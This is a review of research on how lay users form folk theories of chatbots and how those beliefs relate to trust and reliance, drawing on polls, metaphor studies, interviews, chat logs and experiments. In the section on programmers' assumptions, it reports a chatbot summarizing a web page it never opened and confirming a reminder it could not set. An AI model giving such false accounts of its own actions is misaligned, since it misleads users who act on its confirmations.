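# How lay users' folk theories of chatbots form and affect reliance on them

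## What a folk theory is and how reliance is measured

Most people who use a chatbot such as ChatGPT have never learned how it produces its answers, so they form their own ideas. One user may think that it looks answers up in a large database of facts, another that it repeats whatever most websites say. Researchers call such ideas folk theories. A folk theory is an informal explanation, often partial and unspoken, that a person uses to make sense of a system and decide how to interact with it.

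These theories are of interest largely because they may affect whether people check a chatbot's answers. Someone who thinks a chatbot looks facts up has little reason to check a date it gives, while someone who thinks it strings likely words together has reason to check every answer, including the correct ones. But people may not act on their beliefs, so research needs to measure what they do with a chatbot's answers as well as what they believe.

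Calling a theory "folk" describes the kind of explanation and is not a judgement of the person who holds it. Lin (2026) points out in *Six misconceptions about large language models* that researchers and policymakers can hold a technical account and a folk one at the same time. "Stochastic parrots", for instance, began as shorthand for a broad critique of language models, their training data and their harms. It became a folk theory when people used the phrase without that critique, as a general account of what the systems are.

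### From computer viruses to chatbots

Researchers in human-computer interaction, the study of how people use computers, borrowed the idea from anthropology and cognitive science. In *Folk Models of Home Computer Security*, Wash (2010) identified eight folk models among home computer users, four about viruses and other malware and four about hackers. People used these models to choose security software, to decide which expert advice to follow, and to justify ignoring the rest. Attackers assemble hijacked home computers into networks called botnets, which Wash argued are hard to eliminate partly because gaps in the models led many owners to take no steps against them.

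Researchers then turned to social media feeds, where a hidden algorithm chooses which posts a person sees. Eslami, Karahalios and colleagues (2016), in *First I "like" it, then I hide it*, interviewed 40 Facebook users before, during and after showing them alternative versions of the algorithm's output. They found ten folk theories, and users based plans on them. French and Hancock (2017), in *What's the Folk Theory?*, began with metaphors for Facebook's News Feed and Twitter from a study of 3,375 people. Using two further samples, they reduced the metaphors to four theories: the rational assistant, the unwanted observer, the transparent platform and the corporate black box.

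A folk theory can last even if it is false. DeVito, Birnholtz and colleagues (2018), in *How People Form Folk Theories of Social Media Feeds*, argue that usefulness matters more than correctness, and that a theory is "good enough" for a user if it helps them reach a goal. *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms* (2026) also describes social media users holding several competing theories at once, each of which predicts the feed imperfectly but is useful in some situations.

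Unlike a feed, which arranges other people's posts, a chatbot replies in the first person and often in a friendly tone, and users interpret its replies as they would a person's. Some participants in *The Siren Song of LLMs* (2025) took flattering or authoritative replies as attempts by the system to persuade them.

Researchers have not agreed on how much a folk theory has to explain. In *The Algorithm and the User*, DeVito, Hancock and colleagues (2018) set out four definitions then in use. All four describe folk theories as informal knowledge. One requires causal explanations, while another requires only "non-authoritative conceptions of the world" that circulate among non-professionals. A vague sense that "the algorithm" is a mysterious influence meets the looser definition but arguably not the stricter one.

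DeVito, Birnholtz and colleagues reserve the related term "mental model" for a blueprint of how a user thinks a system works, and treat folk theories as less formal and broader. But Sanchez, Yun and colleagues (2027), in *[MM/AI] Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction*, a workshop proposal, observe that researchers often use the two terms interchangeably, so a chatbot study about "mental models" may well be about the same thing as one about "folk theories".

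A more useful distinction is between functional and structural theories. A functional theory covers how a person can use the system, and a structural theory also covers how the system works. Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues (2026), in *From Use to Oversight*, take this distinction from earlier work by Kulesza and colleagues on recommendation systems. "It is good at cover letters and bad at dates" is a functional theory of a chatbot. "It gets dates wrong because it builds them from patterns in text" is structural. Many competent users of machines have only a functional theory. The two categories don't cover everything. Sanchez, Vereschak and Deroy (2026), in *Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction*, reviewed 88 studies of how people understand AI systems and found that researchers also worked with analogies and human-like framings. A user who thinks of a chatbot as a well-read but careless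 colleague has a theory of this kind, which mixes advice about use with a guess about how the system works.

### How a chatbot produces an answer

A chatbot runs on a large language model (LLM), which takes in text and returns a probability for each token, or piece of text, that could come next. Lin describes the stages. Developers first train the model on a very large body of text, adjusting its weights (the numbers that determine its output) until it predicts the next token well. They then adjust the weights again using example answers to instructions and the preferences of human raters, which steers the model towards replies that people judge more helpful, harmless or honest. The weights stay fixed during use. When a user types a question, the product combines it with the company's instructions, the conversation so far and sometimes notes saved from earlier chats. The model returns its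 probabilities, a selection rule picks a token, and the process repeats with that token added until the answer is complete. In a product with live web search, the model's output can trigger a search, and the software adds the results to the model's input, so the answer can draw on pages newer than the training data. The model still composes the sentences, and Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) note in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* that an answer with relevant-looking citations may not reflect what the sources contain.

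Many folk theories are partly true by this account, which makes them hard to score. "It just predicts the next word" accurately describes the model's basic operation but covers little of what the whole product can do. Lin's example is GeneGPT, which connected a model called Codex to online genomics databases and scored 0.83 on a genomics test. LLMs without such tools scored between 0.00 and 0.44.

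Beliefs about memory raise a similar problem. The model's weights do not change during a conversation, so "it learns from me as we talk" is false of the model. But the product may save a profile of the user and feed parts of it into later chats, and the company may keep logs and use them for future training. Whether a chatbot remembers what people tell it therefore depends on the product and its settings, and a survey question that doesn't specify these has no single correct answer.

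### Finding out what people believe

Since folk theories are mostly unspoken, researchers have to draw them out, and each way of doing so can distort the result.

Interviews and tasks in which people think aloud give the fullest picture of folk theories. They are slow, so samples are small. DeVito, Birnholtz and colleagues, for example, spoke to 28 people aged 19 to 25 recruited around one American university. A theory voiced in an interview may also have formed during it, since users in the study by Eslami and colleagues could develop theories quickly after seeing hints of how the feed worked.

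Researchers use drawings and card sorting to have people lay out how they think a system works. DeVito, Birnholtz and colleagues wrote each factor a participant had mentioned on an index card, then asked the participant to arrange the cards to show how the platform chose an audience for a post. Most produced a ranked list or a rough flowchart, but arranging cards encourages people to make a flowchart whether or not they had one in mind. The researchers then handed out extra cards with factors from earlier studies, which helps comparison but also suggests ideas to participants.

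Researchers can easily collect metaphors from thousands of people, but they have to decide what each one implies. Someone who calls a chatbot a parrot may be stating a belief about how it works or repeating a phrase from the news. Closed survey questions remove that guesswork and make groups easy to compare, but they present theories the researcher has already written, so a respondent who has never thought about the matter can still answer.

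Prediction tests measure whether people can predict what the system will do in a given case, which is closer to what users need from a theory. But a correct prediction does not reveal the reasoning behind it, and such tests are hard to design for chatbots because the same prompt can produce different replies and companies replace the models.

Sanchez, Vereschak and Deroy found in their review that researchers' choice among these methods depended more on the type of system and the habits of their research community than on any theory of what a mental model is. When an interview study and a survey disagree about what users think, a difference in method is one of the first explanations to check.

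### Trust, reliance and two rates

Trust is a person's willingness to accept a chatbot's output without checking it. *Why we believe chatbots* (Jaidka and Cai, 2026) defines it similarly and classes it as an attitude. Researchers usually measure trust by asking people about it. Reliance is the behaviour of acting on the output, for example by changing an answer after seeing the chatbot's. People rely on systems they doubt because doing so saves time, and they turn down systems they rate highly. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants' stated reliance on an AI system correlated only moderately with how often they followed its advice (r = .425).

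Over-reliance means accepting a chatbot's output when it is wrong. Under-reliance means rejecting the output, or never seeking it, when it would have been right and useful. In *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) trace the distinction to Parasuraman and Riley, who wrote about the misuse and disuse of automation in 1997.

To measure either one, experimenters need to know what a person would have answered without help. The usual design has two steps. The participant answers alone, then sees the AI's answer and may revise. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments on reliance and found this design in 20 of them. From the results researchers can calculate two rates, which Schemmer and colleagues introduced in 2023:

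- The rate of adopting correct advice (relative AI reliance). Of the cases where the person was wrong and the AI was right, it is the share in which the person switched to the AI's answer.
- The rate of resisting wrong advice (relative self-reliance). Of the cases where the person was right and the AI was wrong, it is the share in which the person kept the right answer.

Ideal reliance would put both at 100%. A low rate of adoption indicates under-reliance, and a low rate of resistance indicates over-reliance.

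Suppose a user working alone gets 60 of 100 questions right. The chatbot is right on 30 of the 40 the user missed and wrong on 10 of the 60 the user got right. Suppose also that the user keeps the answer whenever both are right and stays wrong whenever both are wrong.

| User alone | Chatbot | Questions | After seeing the advice | Right at the end |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Right | Right | 50 | Keeps the answer | 50 |
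| Wrong | Right | 30 | Adopts the advice on 24 | 24 |
| Right | Wrong | 10 | Resists the advice on 4 | 4 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 10 | Stays wrong | 0 |

The user adopts correct advice 80% of the time (24 of 30) and resists wrong advice 40% of the time (4 of 10), for a final score of 78. The user would have scored 80 by always deferring to the chatbot and 90 by taking its advice exactly when it was right. Of the 12 points lost relative to 90, the user lost six by turning down good advice and six by giving up right answers.

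The final score does not show any of this. A user who always deferred would have rates of 100% and 0%, and would still finish two points ahead without judging anything. Blind deference raises the score whenever the chatbot is more accurate than the person, so readers cannot distinguish it from good judgement when a study reports only accuracy.

Studies also count over-reliance in different ways. About half of those that Raees and Papangelis reviewed use an older method, which counts any wrong final answer after wrong advice as over-reliance, even if the person was wrong to begin with. Applied to the same answers from the invented user, the older method gives an over-reliance rate of 80% (16 of the chatbot's 20 wrong answers), while the newer one gives 60% (6 of 10). The under-reliance rate is 7.5% (6 of 80 correct answers) by the older method and 20% (6 of 30) by the newer one.

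Chanda and colleagues measured the two rates in 46 physicians, who each answered 16 dermatology questions alone and then again with CORA, an assistant built on the model Llama-4 Scout that retrieves and cites medical sources. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians adopted correct advice in 110 of 171 cases (64.3%) and resisted wrong advice in 31 of 48 (64.6%). Resistance varied widely with how they judged the citations. Physicians kept their own right answer in only 8 of 23 cases when they thought at least one citation supported CORA's wrong answer, compared with 23 of 25 when no citation seemed to support it. These numbers are small, and physicians who were already unsure may have been more inclined to see support in a source. Even so, neither rate should be treated as a fixed trait of a person.

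The rates also have limits. The two-step design shows every participant the advice, so neither rate captures people who never open a chatbot because they believe it makes everything up, which is a clear case of under-reliance. Most of the evidence comes from artificial settings: 20 of the 22 experiments in the review used lay people or crowd workers, and seven simulated the AI. Both rates also require a known correct answer. But people bring chatbots relationship troubles, creative decisions and moral questions, and Ibrahim and colleagues point out that over-reliance is harder to detect in these areas, which have no clear standard of correctness.

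## What people believe happens when a chatbot answers

In August 2025 the Searchlight Institute, a US think tank, and the polling firm Tavern Research asked 2,301 American adults what an AI system does when someone asks it a question. Forty-five percent thought it looks up the exact answer in a database, 28% thought it uses learned patterns to guess which words should come next, 21% thought it follows a script of prewritten responses, and 6% thought a person in the background writes each reply.

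*How do people think AI works?* (Mishra, 2026) further analysed the pollsters' published data. Regular users did no better than the public as a whole. Of the regular users, 27% chose the next-word answer and 44% chose the database. With four options, random guessing would give the next-word answer 25%, so both groups were close to chance on it. They were not picking at random, though, because far more than 25% chose the database. But the four shares add up to 100%, leaving none for "don't know", so some of the 45% who chose the database may have had no idea and picked the option that sounded least strange.

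Respondents knew more about what chatbots are for. When asked what chatbots do, 86% chose writing and answering questions with text. When asked how AI learns to write, 39% answered that it reads huge amounts of text, 33% that programmers wrote down rules, and 23% that people typed in answers to millions of questions. Frequent users did do better than non-users on this question. This may be because news coverage of AI companies and their training data reaches people who use chatbots, whereas nothing in a chat window shows how the software makes an answer.

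### How wrong is the database answer?

Mishra counts only the next-word answer as correct, so 72% of the public got the question wrong. This standard is too harsh for the products people now use, because many chatbots can search the web, and for them "looking up" describes a real step. That step can also make answers much more accurate. Lin reports that on FreshQA, a test of factual questions, adding retrieved material to the prompt improved GPT-4's accuracy by 32.6% to 49%.

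The belief that a chatbot looks up "the exact answer" is only partly right, because the model still composes the reply after a search. A chatbot can also answer the same prompt differently, whereas a database returns the same entry each time. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (O'Brien, Santos Alves and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research on beginners who thought of code-writing models as databases and so could not explain why one prompt produced two different programs.

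Other "wrong" answers also contain some truth. Lin describes how DeepSeek's official app uses filters to interrupt or overwrite the model's answers on politically sensitive topics, which is close to a script. Developers use curated example answers in the later stages of training, so the 23% who thought people typed in answers were partly right. The "correct" option omits chatbots' use of search and tools.

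The database option therefore probably attracted people with different beliefs. One respondent may have pictured something like a Google search, which is roughly how some products work. Another may have pictured a company file with a finished answer to every question, although no product works that way. Picturing a search would be natural, since people mainly use chatbots to search for information, according to Tech Newsday's *Americans are using AI chatbots more than ever, but most remain skeptical* (2026), a report on a survey in which 49% of US adults said they used chatbots. Mishra suspects that the database belief leads to unwarranted trust, but the Searchlight poll did not test whether people who held it checked answers less.

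The poll also asked about "hallucination", the usual word for a chatbot confidently making things up. About half of respondents (51%) knew this meaning. Another 21% took the word literally and thought the AI creates images in its mind, and 18% thought it meant that too many questions had overwhelmed the system. Non-users were slightly more likely than users to know the meaning (52% to 49%), but sampling error alone could produce a difference of about five points between groups of this size. Still, it is surprising that users were not clearly more likely to know the term for the main fault of the product they use.

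Lagonsin (2026), in *Bospar survey finds Americans confused about AI & brands*, reports that only 23% of 1,021 US adults identified a confident wrong answer as a hallucination, while 26% blamed bad data sources and 30% blamed coding. Bospar is a public relations firm with an interest in how AI describes brands. Its poll and Searchlight's do not show that understanding fell between 2025 and 2026, because Searchlight asked people what the word means, while Bospar described the error and asked them to identify it. Bad data can also cause a confident wrong answer, so people who chose that option were not necessarily confused.

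### What people compare AI to

Polls of this kind limit people to the pollster's options. Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues (2025), in *From tools to thieves*, instead asked Americans for their best metaphor for how AI works, in the form "AI is like…". They recruited about 1,000 people a month through the crowdsourcing site Prolific between May 2023 and August 2024, with four months missing, and told them there were no wrong answers. After removing responses that closely resembled ChatGPT's own, they had about 11,800. Software grouped similar responses and the researchers merged the groups by hand, which left 20 metaphors covering 90% of the responses.

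| Metaphor | Share | What respondents had in mind |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tool | 10% | A calculator, an engine, a Swiss Army knife |
| Brain | 10% | A mind capable of human-level reasoning |
| Search engine | 9% | Something that sifts the internet or a database |
| Assistant | 8% | An employee who does tasks and finds answers |
| Robot | 8% | A machine, sometimes with a human-like body |
| Computer | 7% | Powerful data-processing software |
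| Library | 5% | An encyclopedia or other store of knowledge |
| Future shaper | 5% | A force that will change society for good and ill |
| Genie | 4% | A wizard, fortune teller or other magical being |
| Mirror | 4% | Something that reflects or imitates people |
| Child | 4% | A learner that is still growing |
| Synthesizer | 3% | A painter or chef who combines ingredients |
| Teacher | 3% | A professor, coach or mentor |
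| Friend | 2% | A companion, more or less reliable |
| Lifeform | 2% | A plant or ecosystem that may outgrow control |
| Animal | 2% | A pet or a dog in training |
| Unexplored realm | 2% | The ocean, a jungle, outer space |
| God | 1% | An all-knowing presence |
| Folklore character | 1% | A fairy godmother, an angel, the devil |
| Thief | 0.5% | Someone who steals other people's work and jobs |

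The search engine and the library, the closest answers to Searchlight's database, together account for about 14% of responses, far below Searchlight's 45%. Cheng and colleagues asked earlier and about AI in general, but the question format probably explains much of the difference. Many people who find a database plausible when they see it on a list would have described something else in their own words. One respondent called AI a computer predicting the next word with "no understanding", but such answers were too rare to form their own group.

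People can also use the same metaphor for different reasons. In *Metaphorical perceptions of secondary school students*, a study of how pupils described generative AI, one pupil compared it to a friend because it is always available, and another because its answers are friendly and accurate. Only the second reason has much to do with whether the pupil would check an answer.

Cheng and colleagues scored how human-like each metaphor made AI sound with RoBERTa, an older language model that fills in missing words. The method hides the word "AI" and has the model estimate how likely "he", "she" and "it" are in its place:

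human-likeness = log [ (P(he) + P(she)) / P(it) ]

A score above zero means a human pronoun fits better. "AI is a teacher" scores above zero because "he is a teacher" is much more probable than "it is a teacher". To score warmth and competence, the researchers took words that earlier studies had rated as warm or cold and as competent or incompetent. They turned these words and the metaphors into vectors, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning, and measured which end of each scale a metaphor was closer to. The result runs from −1 to 1.

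All three scores measure the associations of the words people use, so someone who calls AI a teacher may not believe that it resembles a person. Individual scores can also be wrong. The method rated "Shoddy thief" and "It grinds my gears" as warm, and rated a comparison with a "forever friend" who cannot get up and leave as cold. Such errors may largely cancel out over thousands of responses, so the trends deserve more confidence than any single score.

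Over the period, perceived human-likeness rose by 34% and warmth by 41%, while perceived competence fell by 8%. Comparisons to a teacher, friend, assistant, god, child or robot became more common, and comparisons to a computer, search engine, synthesizer or mirror became less common. The researchers recruited a fresh sample each month, so the results show a shift across the public but not how any individual's view changed. The data end in August 2024, so they don't show whether the trend continued with later chatbots.

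Cheng and colleagues then tested how well the metaphors and scores predicted people's reported trust in AI and willingness to adopt it. The full model explained 21% of the variance in trust and 18% in willingness to adopt. Demographics, the date and how often people used AI accounted for over half of that, explaining 12% and 10% by themselves. The 20 metaphors added 3 and 2 percentage points, and the three scores added another 6 and 5 (the figures are rounded). Knowing a person's metaphor therefore helps only modestly to predict their attitude.

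The researchers note that their data cannot show whether the metaphors people choose affect their trust in AI or the reverse. People who already like AI may choose a flattering comparison and then report that they trust it. Warmth and competence predicted trust better than human-likeness did. Women and non-binary respondents used more human-like metaphors than men but trusted AI less, so human-like language is not a reliable sign of trust.

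### Where people think a chatbot's news comes from

The Center for News, Technology & Innovation (CNTI), a research organisation, interviewed people in the US and India who used chatbots at least weekly and followed the news. The Media Research Center (2026), a US campaign group that accuses chatbots of political bias, reports that there were more than 50 interviewees. The interviewees shared their screens and talked through what they were doing. People like them are a minority. In a Pew Research Center survey of 5,153 US adults in August 2025, 9% got news from chatbots often or sometimes and 75% never did.

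CNTI's *Where Information Comes From* describes interviewees who had no clear vocabulary for how a chatbot produces text and instead used words for what people do, such as "reading" and "thinking". Some meant these words only as shorthand, but many assumed that a chatbot had read and understood the pages it linked to, and that its answer therefore matched them. One Indian interviewee called chatbots "nothing but a library" that picks up information stored by humans.

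Most participants took the presence of links as proof of accuracy. They would hover over the list of sites and judge the answer by the sites' reputations without opening them. One American felt no need to check an answer because it could be checked. Believing that the chatbot reads its sources thus leads people to look at the quality of the sources and overlook the summarizing step, where errors often occur. The physicians Chanda and colleagues studied made a related mistake with citations.

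Interviewees sometimes checked answers, mainly when an answer contradicted what they already thought or when a lot depended on it, as with legal rights. The most common method was to ask a second chatbot. Some told the chatbot to use only "verified" sources, which still relies on it to report those sources correctly. Well over half remembered getting inaccurate information, but they kept using chatbots and were more forgiving of them than of news organisations, apparently because they could ask a chatbot to correct itself.

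CNTI's interviewees disagreed about whether chatbots are biased. Some thought a chatbot could not be biased because it has no opinions, or because it combines sources with different viewpoints. Only one, an American, wondered how much weight each source received. Others worried that chatbots might secretly promote products. The Media Research Center reported these interviews as showing that a majority of AI users in the two countries think chatbots are unbiased, but CNTI described its interviewees as divided and warned against generalising about how common any behaviour was. In Verasight's June 2025 poll of 1,000 people, *Americans are split on whether generative AI is neutral*, 39% rejected the idea that generative AI is a neutral tool, 35% accepted it and 26% were unsure.

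### Where people think their own data go

Users also have theories about what happens to the information they type in. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Users' Mental Models of Generative AI Chatbot Ecosystems*, asked 21 people in the US to go through the steps of booking a hotel with ChatGPT and with Google's Gemini, and then to draw where their data went. Gemini used Google's own hotel service, while ChatGPT used a plugin from the travel company Expedia. Neither product handled bookings reliably at the time of the interviews, around when Google renamed Bard to Gemini, so the researchers supplied the prompts and a screenshot of a successful booking.

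The researchers found four models in the drawings, which differ in the part the chatbot plays. The numbers are for Gemini:

- Key player (4 people). The chatbot collects the details, exchanges data with its parent company and completes the booking itself.
- Medium (4 people). The chatbot is only a window onto Google, which arranges the booking.
- Representation (4 people). The chatbot and Google are one and the same.
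- Agent (9 people). The chatbot passes the details straight to the booking service, and the parent company plays no part.

All 21 participants drew the agent model for ChatGPT. They noticed Expedia's logo but left out OpenAI, the company that runs the chatbot and can store what people type. Wang and colleagues consider all four models incomplete or inaccurate.

Twenty of the 21 participants had privacy concerns about Gemini, compared with five about ChatGPT. Wang and colleagues attribute this to people's simpler model of ChatGPT, but their results for individual participants cast some doubt on that. Nine people drew the agent model for both chatbots, and eight of those nine were worried about Gemini but only three about ChatGPT. Since their model was the same in both cases, something else must explain most of the difference. It may be Google's reputation, or it may be the task, since ChatGPT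 gave people a link and left them to finish the booking on Expedia's site. Six participants thought ChatGPT needed no privacy notice because it had not asked them for anything sensitive.

Participants who shared a theory of the chatbot did not always behave alike either. Two saw Gemini and Google as the same thing, but one was fairly relaxed about giving it payment details because Google was familiar, while the other refused because of Google's record on privacy. A researcher would have to know each participant's opinion of Google as well as their theory of the chatbot to predict what they would do.

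### What programmers assumed a chatbot could do

Chat logs show what people assume about a chatbot without anyone asking them. O'Brien and colleagues used WildChat, a public collection of conversations from April 2023 to May 2024 with a free chatbot that ran on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. This chatbot could only read and write text. It could not open web pages, run code or remember earlier conversations, so a request that took one of these abilities for granted was based on a mistake.

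The researchers used language models to screen 11,429 conversations involving the programming language Python, then reviewed the candidates by hand and found 450 with at least one of eight wrong assumptions. The most common was that the chatbot could read a web page or other online resource (221 conversations). Users also treated it as a calculator (85), asked it to run code (84) and asked for images, sound or other non-text output (62). A few expected it to remember an earlier session (8), act on the user's computer (7), know the latest version of a piece of software (6) or clear the conversation on command (5).

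The replies often did little to correct these ideas. By an automated count, which probably misses some cases, the chatbot explicitly said that it could not do something in 30.7% of the 450 conversations. The rate was 62.9% for requests for images and other non-text output but only 25.3% for requests that needed web access. A text-only chatbot can produce a plausible summary of a page it has not opened more easily than it can fake a picture. One user linked to a documentation page and received "key points" about a different method. Another asked for a reminder in two days, and the chatbot confirmed that it had set one for 2pm.

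Users seem to have held on longer to beliefs that the chatbot did not visibly contradict. Counting each internet address as one user, 18% of those who assumed the chatbot had web access did so again in another conversation. None of the 62 who asked for non-text output asked for it again in another conversation. They may have learned the limit when their request failed, but they may also have given up on the chatbot and gone elsewhere, which would look the same in the logs.

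These counts are minimums, since the screening certainly missed some cases. They are also inferences from what people typed. A user who asks for a picture may be testing the chatbot, and several users seem to have pasted in a homework assignment without thinking about which parts the chatbot could do. The calculator category is the least clear-cut, because a language model can often get simple arithmetic right without a calculator.

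Most of these beliefs would have been true of a different product. In 2023, OpenAI let GPT-4 run Python, at first only for paying subscribers who chose the option, so a user who believed that chatbots could run code could be right about ChatGPT but wrong about a similar-looking free chatbot. Such mistakes have more to do with what a company has connected to a language model than with how the model works. None of these users could have learned from an explanation of next-word prediction whether the chatbot could open their link.

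### The theories that experts hold

Lin sets out six misconceptions that recur among scientists, journalists and institutions as well as ordinary users.

| Belief | What is true in it | What it leaves out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A chatbot is just autocomplete | Developers first train the model to predict the next token | Later training, tools and search change what the product can do |
| It gives the average of the internet | Training fits the common patterns in text | Prompts and settings can bring out rarer patterns, and bland answers are often a product choice |
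| It just repeats its training data | Models sometimes reproduce passages word for word | Most answers recombine patterns from many sources |
| It remembers everything about me, or nothing | The weights stay fixed, but the product may store notes | The answer depends on where a given product keeps information |
| Fine-tuning is a removable filter on a neutral core | Some products do add separate filters | Fine-tuning changes the same weights that hold the model's knowledge |
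| It thinks like a human, or understands nothing | Models do many tasks well without a human-like mind | Competence at a task does not settle whether there is a mind behind it |

Lin's paper is a conceptual analysis, so it does not show how many people hold each belief. Its evidence about experts comes mainly from the AI policies of academic publishers and psychology associations. The stronger evidence is that SAGE and the Association for Psychological Science make a sweeping claim in their disclosure rules, telling authors that language models cannot replicate human creative and critical thinking. Lin also objects to the Association's warning that models can produce text that is "linguistically but not scientifically plausible". This is weaker evidence, because the warning is correct and any theory of language models has to be inferred from it.

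CNTI corrects interviewees who talk about chatbots "thinking" by explaining that chatbots answer from patterns and algorithms, not reasoning. Lin, however, says that current models can do multistep reasoning in some areas. An interviewee who accepted CNTI's correction would therefore move from one half of the sixth misconception to something close to the other half.

The sixth is also the hardest to score. Lin holds that language models have no human-like understanding, unified beliefs or consciousness, but adds that the framework does not settle whether they genuinely understand or reason. If experts have not settled the question, a survey cannot fairly mark a lay answer as simply wrong, as it can the belief that a person types each reply.

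## How terms, analogies and public messages shape these beliefs

Li, Kim and Lou (2026), in *Into the black box*, analysed focus groups of lay users and found that these users form theories of chatbots in three ways: by interpreting terms such as "machine learning", by drawing conclusions from their own use of a chatbot, and by comparing it with familiar objects. The theories covered where a chatbot's knowledge comes from and how it works, what the chatbot is like, and what users can expect of it. They also shaped users' strategies for using one.

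Lay users can misunderstand technical terms that also have everyday meanings. In computing, "machine learning" means adjusting a program with examples until its output improves. Someone who knows only the everyday meaning of "learning" could conclude that a chatbot learns as a pupil does, or that it learns from every conversation, although the model's weights stay fixed during use. The everyday meaning of "hallucination" similarly misled some respondents to the Searchlight poll.

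Using a chatbot gives people evidence about that product, but only about what it visibly does. In O'Brien and colleagues' chat logs, users could easily see that a chatbot had not drawn a picture, but not that it had never opened their link.

An analogy creates many expectations at once, including some that don't fit. One of CNTI's interviewees thought of a chatbot as a library. Someone with that view could infer, largely correctly, that people wrote the material a chatbot draws on, but could also wrongly infer that a person wrote the answer.

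Focus groups are good at revealing these sources of belief but not at separating them, because members hear one another's terms and comparisons. Testing whether a particular message changes what people believe requires randomly assigning people to receive different messages.

### Three videos about the same technology

In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions*, Chen, Dharmasiri and colleagues (2025) ran a study in November 2024 with 470 US adults recruited through Prolific. The participants had no background in computer science and reported little knowledge of AI, though about 94% had at least a bachelor's degree. One group watched no video. The other three each watched a different video, under five minutes long, that presented LLMs as machines, as tools or as companions.

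The researchers based the three videos on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that people can explain a complex system by its physical workings, its purpose, or its beliefs and intentions. All three had the same narrator, a similar structure and a short explanation of how LLMs learn from very large amounts of text. They differed mainly in one section and the closing lines.

| Video | Main section | What the narrator called LLMs at the end | Why the narrator said people should learn about them |
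| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Machine | How an LLM predicts one word at a time, using context and probability | Computer programs | To use them more safely and effectively |
| Tool | What LLMs are useful for, with tips such as being specific | Tools | To obtain reliable information |
| Companion | How LLMs can show empathy, have a personality and support lonely people | "Social and intelligent beings" | To know how they can understand us and when we can trust them |

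Companies and journalists already use language like that of the companion script, whose narrator compared talking to an LLM with talking to "a close friend who truly cares about you". The website of Replika, a companion chatbot, advertises "the AI companion who cares". Chen and colleagues took examples of two of their messages from a single New York Times article about Anthropic's chatbot Claude. The article described language models as "prediction machines" and reported that some users called Claude their best friend.

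Participants then rated LLMs on 40 capacities, such as having intentions, remembering and feeling tired, from 1 (not at all capable) to 7 (highly capable). A statistical analysis grouped these as cognitive, emotional or physiological. The companion group gave higher ratings than the other participants for cognitive capacities (5.00 against 4.47) and emotional ones (2.15 against 1.62). Every group rated physiological capacities close to 1. The companion group also judged LLMs more human-like (2.62 against 2.15).

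The effect remained after the researchers removed five capacities that the companion video had mentioned, so participants had drawn conclusions beyond what they had just heard. Chen and colleagues leave open how this happened. The video may have made LLMs seem more human in general, which then led participants to attribute mental capacities to them, or it may have changed beliefs about particular capacities. The unchanged physiological ratings fit the second explanation slightly better, but they don't rule out the first, since a person can think a program is human-like and still notice that it has no body.

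Even after the companion video, the average emotional rating was near the bottom of the scale, and most viewers did not believe that chatbots have feelings. The instructions may also have increased the effect. The researchers asked participants who had watched a video to answer from their prior experience and "what you just learned in the video", which invited them to treat the narrator as an authority.

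People who watched the machine video learned about next-word prediction and answered questions about it, but neither they nor the tool group rated LLMs' mental capacities reliably lower than people who had watched no video. One possible reason is that people can accept that an LLM picks likely words and still believe that it reasons in order to pick them.

Watching any video made people more confident in their ratings (4.95, against 4.47 without one). The companion video also shifted people's beliefs about LLMs' minds, while the machine video left those beliefs about the same.

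Trust followed a different pattern from mind attribution. The tool group's average rating of trust in LLM results was 4.77 and the companion group's was 4.31, with the other two groups in between. Presenting a chatbot as a friend therefore made it seem more capable of thought and feeling without making its output seem more dependable. The tool and companion groups differed reliably from each other, but neither differed reliably from the group that saw no video, so the result does not show that the companion video reduced trust. The scripts' last lines may explain some of the difference between the two videos. The tool narrator closed by talking about obtaining reliable information, while the companion narrator asked when people can trust LLMs at all.

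People who watched the tool or machine video also felt more confident than the no-video group that they could get an LLM to do what they wanted (5.39 for tool and 5.15 for machine, against 4.70). The machine group felt more positive about LLMs overall as well (4.98 against 4.48), which suggests that explaining how the technology works does not necessarily put people off it.

### What people did with the answers

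In August 2025 Chen and colleagues showed the same videos to a new sample of 604 people, again with a no-video group, and this time also measured reliance. All participants used LLMs at most once or twice a week. Each answered eight two-choice factual questions, such as whether food takes 7 or 30 seconds to reach the stomach. Each question appeared beside an answer from "Theta", a fictitious system whose replies the researchers had prepared in advance with GPT-4o.

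The researchers independently varied whether Theta's answer was correct and whether its explanation was consistent or contradicted itself. Each participant saw two replies of each of the four resulting kinds. For the question of whether people can scuba dive at the sunken city of Port Royal in Jamaica, the four versions were roughly as follows.

| | Consistent | Inconsistent |
| --- | --- | --- |
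| Correct | Yes. Divers can explore the remains on organised dives. | Yes. The government has banned diving there completely, and tour companies take divers to see it. |
| Incorrect | No. The water is too deep for recreational diving. | No. The site is buried, and it is a popular diving destination all year. |

This design separates people's responses to errors from their responses to contradictions. The researchers had chosen obscure questions, so most participants could not tell whether Theta was right, but anyone who read carefully could notice a contradiction.

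Participants gave the same answer as Theta 75% of the time. They agreed with 85% of its consistent replies and 62% of its inconsistent ones. They spent longer on the inconsistent replies (77 seconds against 57) and were about twice as likely to ask a follow-up question about them. Whether Theta was right made less difference. People spent slightly longer on its correct replies (71 seconds against 63) and asked slightly more follow-up questions about them (34% against 29%). They agreed with it more often when it was wrong (80% against 71%), though this difference was not quite statistically significant. Chen and colleagues suggest that some participants already held the mistaken belief.

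The videos barely changed overall agreement, which ranged from 74% in the tool group to 77% in the companion group, although the researchers had expected a difference. But the machine group reacted more strongly to contradictions. It agreed with 87% of consistent replies and 57% of inconsistent ones, compared with 62% of inconsistent ones across all participants. The machine video seems to have made people more alert to a visible flaw without making them distrust Theta in general.

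The machine group was more sceptical of inconsistent replies, but this does not show that they were better at judging when to rely on Theta. Half of the inconsistent replies were correct, so participants who rejected them lost good advice as often as bad. Participants answered about 45% of the questions correctly whether Theta's replies were consistent or not, slightly worse than tossing a coin. In everyday use, a contradiction may be a better sign of error than it was here, and the same scepticism could then help.

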